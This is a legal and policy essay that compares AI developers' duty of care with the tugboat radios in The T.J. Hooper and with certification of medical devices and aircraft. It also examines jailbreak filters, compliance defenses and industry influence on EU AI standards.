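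In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that industry custom did not excuse a tug company for failing to provide radio receivers on tugs that lost their barges in a storm. Common practice is usually careful enough, he wrote, but a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts have the final word. His decision was easier because receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable, they would have prevented the loss, and one company already supplied its tugs with them.

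Filters that screen a chatbot's conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction are a modern equivalent, because some developers use them and others don't. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that such filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its tests from 86% to 4.4%, but added about 24% to the cost of running the model. In January 2026 it described a version that added about 1%.

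Suppose a rival spends $100 million a year running its model, and the filters would reduce its expected losses by $5 million. Under the test Hand wrote later, the filters aren't worth buying at $24 million a year, but they clearly are at $1 million. Once the price has fallen that far, the rival can't defend itself by showing that most developers have no such filter. A claimant still has to prove that the cheaper version was available when the rival released its model and would have stopped this particular harm.

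The comparison with radios is imperfect. A receiver works equally well on any tug, while a filter trained for one model may do badly on another. Claimants could also see whether a tug had an aerial, but developers keep many of their safeguards secret. Courts should also be wary of making the best-equipped laboratory's newest idea the minimum standard for every developer, since it may not work.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Claimants could then rely on the system itself without having to prove what its engineers were thinking. But in *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held a tugboat owner liable because its tugs lacked working radios. A court that examined only the defendant's AI system could similarly overlook a missing safeguard, so it also needs evidence of what competitors had.

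### Why compliance rarely ends a case

A developer that followed a recognised standard can show a jury that it took risk seriously and did what independent specialists recommended. This evidence is often persuasive but usually not conclusive, because committees tend to write minimum requirements that most companies can meet, and a standard may have been written before the danger arose. NIST's advice on testing is also general, so a developer could follow all of it without ever testing a three-hour conversation with a teenager.

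American courts take a similar view of compliance with government regulations. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, which many judges consult, treats compliance as relevant evidence that doesn't rule out a defect. Some states give compliance more weight. In Texas, compliance with a mandatory federal safety standard creates a presumption in the manufacturer's favour, but a claimant can rebut it by showing that the standard was inadequate. NIST's framework isn't mandatory, so following it wouldn't create this presumption.

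Compliance is strongest as a defense when a regulator has approved the design itself. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the design of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved through its most demanding procedure. The Court noted that reviewers spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. Devices that go through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours, generally don't get this protection. No American or EU authority approves general-purpose models before release, so their developers have no comparable defense.

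In Europe, the presumption attached to a cited standard covers only the AI Act, so it doesn't bar a product liability claim.

A company's claim to follow a standard can also be used against it. If a company advertises that it follows NIST's framework but skips the testing, a claimant's lawyer can use the published framework to show which precautions the company knew about. The same will be true of the minimum standards that the White House Accord companies are due to adopt in January 2027.

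### Medical devices and aircraft

Designers of medical devices and aircraft have worked under detailed legal duties for decades. Since February 2026, the FDA's rules on device design have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard and another example of a private document becoming law.

| Step | Medical device in the United States | Airliner in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | The company states who will use the device and for what, and turns this into measurable requirements | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settles which safety rules apply and adds special conditions for novel features |
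| Plan the proof | The company plans its design stages, reviews and tests | The company proposes how it will prove compliance with each rule |
| Check the design | Tests show that the design meets the written requirements | Analysis, laboratory tests and ground tests cover each rule |
| Try it in use | Users or patients try the device in real or simulated conditions | Test pilots fly the aircraft |
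| Sign off | Named staff sign and date the records, and the FDA clears or approves most riskier devices before sale | Company engineers with delegated authority approve much of the evidence, and the FAA issues the type certificate |
| Change it | The company reviews and retests the change, and may need the FDA's permission | The company needs approval for a change to the certified design |

An insulin pump might be required to deliver within 5% of the set dose. Engineers first measure whether it does. They then watch patients use it, because even an accurate pump is dangerous if people misread the screen. AI developers often do only the first check.

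DO-178C, the guidance that manufacturers normally follow for aircraft software, calls for extensive evidence. Engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the most critical software, they must also show that every condition in a decision can affect its outcome.

### Whether the analogy holds

These methods depend on knowing what the product is for. The maker of an app that advises patients on their medicines can write down that the app must never tell a patient to take a weekly drug daily, and then test whether it does. The developer of the underlying model can't list everything the model should do for students, programmers and patients. It also can't trace a requirement to particular parameters, so it could supply very little of the tracing from requirements to code that DO-178C calls for.

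Engineers can also use data on aircraft parts to calculate how much a backup helps. If two independent sensors each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice, the chance rises about 1,000-fold, to roughly one in 10 million. Safeguards for language models are much more like the second case. A prompt that tricks a model may well trick a filter built from a similar model, and nobody knows how often this happens.

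The analogy therefore works well for a product with a defined use but poorly for the general model inside it. Some of the methods still transfer. A developer can write exact requirements for known dangers, such as help with nerve agents, have someone outside the design team review each stage, keep a dated record of decisions, and retest after every update. The FDA lets the maker of an AI device get a plan for future changes approved in advance, provided later updates stay within the plan. A device maker that rents a language model would struggle to stay within its plan if the supplier could replace the model at short notice, so it should insist on a fixed version.

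Sign-off may be the most useful practice for AI developers to copy from other safety-critical industries. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) draws on those industries to explain how a developer should divide four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Naming the person who owns a risk makes it harder to assume that somebody else checked it.

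But sign-off by insiders has limits, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and assumed that pilots would react quickly if it activated wrongly. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work in 2020.

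### Who writes the standards

Delegation is also the main complaint about AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't settle which is right because the membership list doesn't name the experts' employers and the committee's code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another.

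Secrecy about a standard is hard to defend once the standard has legal effect. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. The Commission argues that this interest doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, which cover the stage when lobbying would be most effective.

The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

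The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes engineers who know the technology, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This is largely true. Officials who have never trained a model would probably write tests that are easy to cheat or impossible to run. Large companies also don't run the process alone. A small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the EU gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards.

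The European Commission (2025) told the campaign group that it isn't responsible for what the standards bodies write, only for deciding whether to endorse their standards. It has since put more emphasis on its duty to monitor those bodies closely. Its checklist for endorsement includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". The draft risk management standard will be difficult to assess against these criteria because it lets each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

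The need for expertise justifies letting engineers design the tests, but it is a much weaker reason to let companies decide how many failures the public should tolerate. An engineer can estimate how many heart attacks a triage tool will miss, but has no special authority to say that one in 1,000 is acceptable. The Commission could keep the committee's methods and set the acceptable failure rate itself, at least for uses where hospitals already know how often doctors make the same mistake. The AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" when standards fall short, although the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.
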